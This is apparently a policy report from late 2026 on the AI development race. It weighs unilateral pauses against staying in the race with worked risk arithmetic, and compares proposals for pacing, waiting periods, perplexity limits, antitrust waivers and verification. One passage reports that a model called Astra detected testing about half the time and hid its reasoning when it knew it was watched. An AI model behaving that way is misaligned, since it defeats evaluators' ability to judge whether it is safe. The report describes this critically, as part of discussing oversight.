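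Alexander's answer only partly succeeds. Plan C includes an agreement, but only among companies that count as careful, and only after they have raced to get ahead of everyone else. Companies and countries outside the group have no reason to see this as anything but an attempt to beat them.

However, Buterin's test also has a weakness, because a rule that would be excellent if everyone followed it can still do harm if only careful developers do. SURA passes the test easily, since nobody would build the dangerous system if every developer stopped unilaterally. Alexander's complaint is that careless developers won't apply the test.

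### A pause that can end

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of stopping alone, and that Alexander admits this far into his essay. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products, so it keeps its people and income. If others don't follow, it resumes training.

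Such a pause risks only part of a company's lead. The company can also begin without negotiating, because it first defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and later works with others to adapt the definition. Irving therefore rejects Alexander's claim that a company would agree more readily to a conditional pause, which starts only when others pause too. A company that promised this would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do.

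Irving's plan doesn't completely avoid this difficulty, since the company eventually has to judge whether its pause has influenced anyone. But it makes that judgment after it has stopped, and if it announces in advance how long it will wait, it can't lose its whole lead waiting for rivals to respond.

### When staying lowers the total risk

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a careful developer builds superintelligence first and 30 per cent if another developer does. A careful developer is deciding whether to stay in the race. If it stays, it makes everyone go faster, which adds *a* percentage points to the risk whoever wins. Let *s* be the number of percentage points by which its presence raises the chance that a careful developer arrives first. Staying lowers the total risk if

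*s* × (0.30 − 0.15) > *a*.

Suppose that staying brings superintelligence forward by 12 months, and each lost month of preparation adds a quarter of a percentage point of risk. Then *a* is 3, and *s* must be above 20 for staying to be safer. If a careful developer has a 40 per cent chance of building it first when this one stays, and a 10 per cent chance when this one leaves (since another careful company might win), then *s* is 30. Staying is then slightly safer, with a total risk of 27 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent for leaving.

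The 15 per cent depends on how much time the careful developer has for safety work at the end. It assumes a six-month lead, with each month taking 2.5 points off the 30 per cent. Each other row in this table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Shift needed (points) | Actual shift (points) | Risk if it stays | Risk if it leaves | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 | 30 | 27% | 28.5% | Stay |
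| Staying speeds up arrival by 24 months | 40 | 30 | 30% | 28.5% | Leave |
| The lead is two months | 60 | 30 | 31% | 29.5% | Leave |
| The lead is ten months | 12 | 30 | 23% | 27.5% | Stay |
| If it leaves, another careful company has a 25% chance of winning | 20 | 15 | 27% | 26.3% | Leave |

The answer reverses if staying in the race brings arrival forward by more than 18 months, or if the lead is shorter than four months. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how people who broadly agree about the danger can reach opposite conclusions because of modest differences in the other inputs.

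The table leaves out two effects that people in this dispute care about. One is a careful developer's influence on its rivals. In the second row, if the developer's example also cut the risk from other developers from 30 per cent to 27, the risk if it stayed would fall from 30 per cent to 28.2, and staying would again be slightly safer than leaving.

Leaving publicly could also make a global pause more likely. Suppose a pause would reduce the risk to 5 per cent but has no chance of happening if the company stays. In the starting example, leaving is then safer if it raises the chance of a pause above about 6.4 per cent.

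The required chance is far smaller for one employee. If the company has 5,000 staff who contribute equally, one person's share of the 1.5-point benefit of staying is 0.0003 points. Resigning is then better if it creates more than about a 1 in 80,000 chance of a global pause. For a researcher who contributes 100 times as much as the average employee, the figure is about 1 in 800. A resignation that millions of people hear about might well create that much of a chance, though one that nobody notices would not. One can therefore consistently think that Coxon was right to leave and that Anthropic should stay.

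### Disagreements about facts

Alexander's opponents have the weakest case for leaving if careless companies take over all of a departing company's work. If those companies slow down instead, as they do in Gan's model, leaving becomes more attractive. When an employee leaves, the replacement may be just as skilled but less worried, and a company that gradually fills up with such people may hire fewer alignment researchers. Comparing how safety teams change after well-known departures would give some evidence of whether this happens.

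In mid-2026 Anthropic was level with OpenAI, and the two were only about three to five months ahead of Google DeepMind. Under Plan C, the careful companies therefore have a lead to use only if OpenAI counts as one of them, and Coxon says many people there haven't grasped the stakes. Even if it does, the lead is close to the four months at which the example's result reverses. The careful companies would also have to know how close their rivals were, but rivals can keep their best models secret. If they thought they had six months but had only two, a less careful company could overtake them in the middle of their safety work.

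Alexander and Oliver Habryka disagree about whether alignment work can wait until the end. Alexander thinks a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90 per cent chance of working. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent and reasons that a well-executed plan should have less than half that risk. Habryka finds it wild to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months.

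Mowshowitz's position is between theirs. He thinks the companies might succeed by combining enough short-term fixes to keep models under control until the models can do alignment research themselves. But he thinks asking AI to do this research is close to the worst possible plan, because a flawed system can pass its mistakes on to its successors. He adds that the companies may carry out even a workable plan badly, or solve alignment and then use the resulting systems disastrously.

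If late research can't work, it matters much less who arrives first. Suppose the risk is 90 per cent with a careful developer and 95 per cent with any other. If speed again adds three points of risk, the careful developer would have to raise the chance of a careful winner by 60 points to offset them, so most people who hold this view should want it to leave. An early test of whether late research can work would be to hide known flaws in a model and see whether AI systems find and fix them without human help. Success would be encouraging, but it couldn't show that they would find flaws in a system more capable than themselves.

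### Disagreements about morality

Suppose everyone accepted the starting example, in which staying lowers the risk by 1.5 points. Someone who cares only about the total risk should want the careful developer to stay. Someone who thinks it is wrong to help build something that may kill everyone could still want the developer to leave, because they hold people more responsible for dangers they create than for dangers they fail to prevent.

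Such a person might make an exception for a large enough benefit. If they required staying to halve the risk, the starting example could never meet that requirement. Even if a careful developer stayed and was certain to win, the risk would be 18 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent if it left. Mowshowitz says that building such a system seems "rather deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself whatever its results. But he doesn't treat moral rules as absolute, and accepts that costs and benefits must count at some point. He and Alexander therefore disagree partly about how large the benefit has to be.

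Coxon's objection to a private company taking this gamble raises the separate issue of who has the right to accept a risk for everybody else. A company might be right that its presence makes a catastrophe less likely, but the people who would die in one haven't agreed to let it try. Supporters of Plan C can answer that those people haven't agreed to the careless companies' plans either. That answer is persuasive if the only aim is to reduce the danger, but it doesn't give the careful company permission to take the risk.

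Buterin's objection is partly factual and partly moral. Evaluators and a company's record can help answer the factual question of whether it is as careful as it believes. The moral question is how much it should trust its own judgment when rivals are just as sure of theirs, and a company that expects to control a superintelligence has an unusually strong reason to be humble about its judgment.

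## Proposals for slowing down together

Alexander and Coxon disagree about whether a careful developer should stay in the race, but both would prefer a slowdown that several developers join. In 2026 people in the industry began to call this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. In his September essay, Amodei says that under pacing, companies would take enough time to align and secure their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He says this doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

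### How pacing changes the payoffs

A pacing agreement tries to make racing less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, a developer does one point better by racing than by slowing, whatever its rival does. Suppose both accept a limit, inspectors catch a cheater with probability *q*, and a cheater who is caught loses *F* points. Slowing is then the better choice if

*qF* > 1.

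The penalty for cheating has to be more than two points if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and more than ten if they catch a tenth. In an assurance game, an agreement can work without a penalty.

So three details matter in every proposal: what it limits, who checks, and what happens to a developer that breaks the limit.

### From an employees' letter to a draft law

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, according to Scientific American. The mechanism would be loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The company gave few specifics, but said the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine.

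The employees' letter calling for a way to slow development followed in late July. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes several interpretations of it. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. Another commentator admits to having no idea how to do this or measure the speed.

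AI can speed up AI research. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the people by 23 per cent. One project can't show when AI will automate all AI research, but it explains why employees were worried about speed in particular.

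Amodei's September plan has three steps, which he says needn't happen strictly in order. First, companies admit embedded evaluators. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

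Altman endorsed a version of the plan within hours and explained his view in more detail a few days later. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that the older safety frameworks focused on releasing finished models, and that companies now need tools for developing models safely. OpenAI had begun writing a safety case, an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable.

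By November Amodei wanted a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
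3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. Regulators block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. A qualified agency sets the levels.

Amodei prefers the fifth principle to a cap on computing power, but he doesn't propose any actual levels.

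Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI leaves companies to agree on these standards, and doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

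The table compares these plans with the accord that several companies signed at the White House in September.

| Plan | What it would control | Who would check | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | The rate of unchecked AI progress | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators would report it |
| Amodei's proposed law | Training, internal use and release of dangerous models | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Regulators could block the model |
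| OpenAI's two principles | How capable models become before safeguards catch up | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | An outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |

Of the four plans, only the proposed law would impose a definite penalty. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the other three depend on bad publicity as the penalty.

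### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Amodei's fourth principle, the most specific, would bar a company for an initial 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable model to advance future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running out of control.

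Anthropic is trying a shorter version. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model in research to develop upcoming models. The technology news site InfoQ adds that Anthropic can immediately use a model it has found to be safe for cybersecurity, alignment and other research with a direct safety purpose. Amodei accepts that 14 days is much less than he wants from Congress, but thinks it is enough to prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends.

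Researchers can keep using the old model while they wait to use a new one, so the wait slows progress more when the new model is a bigger improvement. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast, waiting *W* days to use it delays the next model by *W*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 120 days | 125 days | 140 days | 150 days |
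| 3 times as fast | 60 days | 69 days | 100 days | 120 days |
| 10 times as fast | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

If the new model is only somewhat better, a 14-day wait adds just five days to a four-month project. If it is ten times as fast, a 90-day wait makes the project more than five times as long. The comparison with a control rod is therefore a good one, because the wait has little effect in ordinary conditions and a large effect when progress is about to accelerate out of control. The wait also limits how many times a year one model can help build the next, to at most 26 with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

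The arithmetic holds if companies follow the spirit of the rule, but they could get around it. A company could make many small improvements, none of which counts as advancing the frontier. It could use an unfinished version of a model, since Anthropic's 14 days begin after training. It could also label capabilities research as safety research, since the difference isn't always clear. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and it then made ChatGPT a much better product. An evaluator would have to see how a company classifies its research, as well as when it used each model.

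### Perplexity as a common measure

A limit on capability also requires a way to measure it. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposed using perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen, and a lower score means better predictions.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model scoring 0.99 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 per cent, and one scoring 0.76 gave it 47 per cent. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, although the improvement in prediction looks small. He expects more capabilities of that importance between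 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

He wants developers to commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, so as models approach it, smaller gains will reflect larger increases in ability.

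The third weakness is the most serious for pacing. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's score, they could still have built most of what OpenAI released before 2026. A perplexity limit therefore needs a second limit on what companies do after pretraining.

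In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objects that different developers' scores aren't directly comparable. This problem may be easier to fix. Evaluators could test every company's models on the same secret collection of new text and calculate the error per character instead of per token, which removes the effect of dividing text into tokens differently. Differences in training data would still affect the scores. OpenAI's published figures come from its private code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

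Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure but thinks it is much better than computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a cap on chips would gradually lose its effect.

OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe what a model is doing. But 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's proposal would be more convincing if the company said whether Astra would have met the standard it now wants for everyone.

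### Competition law

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to train models more slowly, a court could see that as an agreement to limit output.

A safety motive might not protect developers that agree to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because it rested on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable.

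Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked in September for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

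Altman says that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or a law before they start. He is right about steps that each company takes alone, such as admitting evaluators, writing safety cases or publishing perplexity scores, but his claim is less convincing for the common limits that OpenAI now proposes, because competitors would have to agree on them. An agreement on what safeguards a model needs would be easier to defend than one on how fast companies may develop models, since American law already gives some protection to organisations that set technical standards.

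Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. But a favourable answer doesn't stop customers or smaller rivals from suing for three times their losses. An act of Congress would give firmer protection. If Congress set the limit itself, as Amodei wants, the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

Under a broad waiver, AI developers might agree, in private talks about safety, not to recruit one another's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies settled federal charges over such agreements in 2010. An agreement of this kind among AI developers would end the competition for recruits on which Amodei's race to the top depends. A waiver could reduce this danger if it covered only written safety limits, excluded prices, pay and customers, required a government observer at meetings, and expired after a year or two unless Congress renewed it.

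### Progress that outsiders can't see

In his September essay, Amodei models an international speed limit on self-improvement on the SALT treaties of the 1970s. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count the missiles those treaties capped, but nobody outside a data centre can measure the rate of self-improvement. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause.

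This objection is strong against any agreement that relies on monitoring from outside. Hidden capabilities also make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The 1987 missile treaty, which Anthropic loosely had in mind in June, is a better precedent than SALT because it let inspectors into the other side's territory. American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory, checking what came out.

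Embedded evaluators could do something similar inside AI companies, but only if they can see enough and report what they see. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that when METR found that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public for commercial reasons. A rival deciding whether to keep its own promise would have to trust METR's word. That may be acceptable with one respected evaluator and two companies, though it means relying heavily on a single nonprofit.

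Amodei's law would also reach models that companies keep in-house, because it covers training and internal use as well as release.

### Developers that don't join

Demis Hassabis supported a version of Amodei's plan within hours in September, but Freedom Bunker reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

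These releases show that Google was competing hard, but they don't establish that it rejected pacing. A company may finish training a model months before releasing it, and OpenAI and Anthropic also released models that November. It would be more informative to know whether Google uses a new model in its own AI research straight away, whether it has slowed any training run for safety, and whether it will let outsiders compare its perplexity scores with OpenAI's.

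A company that didn't join a slowdown could catch up quickly. In mid-2026 Google was roughly three to five months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two slowed to half speed and Google didn't slow, it would catch up in six to ten months. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably keep to a slowdown for a few months without Google, but they would have a strong reason to return to full speed within a year.

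OpenAI says it wants shared standards to keep more cautious companies from falling behind. It says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. Amodei goes further and wants governments to make the rules compulsory, as they do for aircraft and medicines.

### The White House

President Trump rejected the September proposal within days. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If they believe this, they will see any slowdown that lets China catch up as a disaster, however much it improves safety.

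On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as morally binding, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

The accord gives the companies a reason to keep talking. Amodei says it recommends that the whole industry take steps similar to embedded evaluators. Altman says that under the accord the companies agreed to establish standards and best practices, and that discussing perplexity could help. But a company that wanted to race could hire an auditor, set up the committee and keep training as fast as before.

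People who oppose new rules have suggested relying on product liability, under which courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. *ModelTalk* discusses this argument in connection with David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Amodei wants to keep liability and says obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, but he doesn't think liability is enough. Mowshowitz agrees, because the threat of lawsuits gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay for at most a fifth of it.

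States could act without the White House. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter in most areas.

### China

Amodei wants the United States to slow down and to preserve its lead over China through limits on chip exports, tighter security and measures against distillation. A columnist in The New Indian Express sees a contradiction in this, citing a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leading country pauses while the trailing country speeds up to take advantage. According to the columnist, this outcome ends when the trailing country fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. But Amodei's essay has three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information on AI incidents with China.

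The two policies don't have to conflict. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and all the American ones slow to half speed, the lead lasts 14 months. Export controls could extend the lead, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to copy. But this only gives the American companies time, and if they don't persuade China that the danger is real before it runs out, they will still be in the same race.

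Chinese officials may also see the controls as the true purpose of the plan, which would give them little reason to join. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's Al development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Amodei suggests four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. The lower levels are much more realistic because neither government benefits if terrorists can make a plague, and preventing that doesn't require either government to reveal how fast its AI is improving. In September the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which is close to the information-sharing that the columnist thinks Amodei neglects. Altman says companies most clearly need a government's help with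 international coordination.

### Telling a safety measure from a cartel

Competitors have slowed technology together before. In 1969 the American government accused the large carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce smog, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases, the companies were accused of holding back technology that protected the public. A pacing agreement between AI developers should instead slow their work on capabilities while they spend more on safety, and an auditor could check whether they were doing both.

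Safety rules can also keep out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the association that writes America's electrical code with supporters and narrowly defeated a proposal to allow plastic pipe. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard, which some of them may have sincerely believed.

The New Indian Express answers Trump's question about regulation by citing a 1971 paper in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

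Sacks makes the most specific charge against Anthropic. InfoQ quotes him as saying that sample legislation the company circulated in Congress would cover any model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about 1 per cent of what today's frontier models use. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. He says the draft also counts training after the original run, so a small company that adapted a freely available model could face audits, embedded evaluators and court-ordered pauses. Unlike large developers, it might not be able to afford these measures.

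Amodei says that Anthropic never intended this and supports rules that apply only or mainly to frontier companies. The wording of the next draft will be good evidence of Anthropic's intentions. If Anthropic raises the threshold, or exempts companies with low revenue as California does for its strictest duties, Sacks's objection will be much weaker. If Anthropic keeps pressing for the low threshold after Sacks has explained its effect, his charge will be more credible.

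A criticism may also apply to one part of a plan but not another. A fixed expense, such as an annual audit, protects large companies because they can most easily afford it. A ceiling on capability affects the leader first. If the leading model has a perplexity score of 0.76 and the ceiling is at 0.70, the leader soon has to stop while everyone behind it may continue to catch up. The waiting period likewise applies to models that advance the frontier, so it wouldn't hold back a start-up far behind. A company trying to protect its lead would prefer the audits to the ceiling. Where OpenAI wants the first limit set, and what it says once a rival catches up, would therefore reveal something about its motives.

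Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, worries about who would write and enforce the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy but none on making sure that the officials who could shut it down are trustworthy. He expects the leading companies to write the rules and keep others out. OpenAI could face a related criticism, because it says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence but proposes standards that developers would agree among themselves.

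A proper public process would address much of this concern. Congress could set the aim, an agency could publish its evidence before choosing a threshold, and companies or citizens could challenge its decisions in court. Smaller developers and independent scientists should have seats on any body that writes the standards, and no company should be able to require others to use a safety product it sells. If the leading companies supported safety rules but opposed these arrangements, that would suggest they wanted control.

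Some users quoted by InfoQ fear that governments, rich people and large companies will keep the strongest models for themselves. Altman warns that a single person or company with extraordinarily powerful AI could impose its views on everyone else. Unlike a limit on training, a limit on public releases alone would make this danger worse, because developers could keep using better models than outsiders could buy.

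Others suspect ordinary business motives. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing, and an InfoQ commenter thinks OpenAI wants a freeze because it is running out of cash. Good and commercial motives can lead to the same announcement, so a company's behavior when pacing loses it money is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic announced more restraint after it had listed, which counts a little against the marketing explanation, though a listed company still cares about its share price. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic kept to its waiting period after a rival had taken its customers.

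Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says that Anthropic's lobbying seeks minimal oversight, regardless of what its essays say. Diario TI notes that an Anthropic draft bill, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws, while Amodei opposed doing so in most areas in his November essay. Anthropic may have changed its mind in between, and its next draft bill will show whether it did.

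### What had happened by early December 2026

By then, the companies had mostly acted separately. Besides postponing pretraining, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. InfoQ reports that Anthropic had also held back some new frontier models until its programs for detecting misuse improved, and had restricted its own staff's use of another model during further testing.

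OpenAI paused some of its training, began writing safety cases before large training runs, and published its perplexity scores, which help competitors see how far ahead it is. Several companies let in outside evaluators, on terms that varied widely. The United States and China agreed on a hotline.

The joint limits were still only proposals. Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date for one. Amodei had not named any capability levels. The 60 to 90 day wait and the power to block a dangerous model would need an act of Congress. Amodei called Anthropic's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company still had to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It said it might lengthen its 14-day wait and would publish any change.
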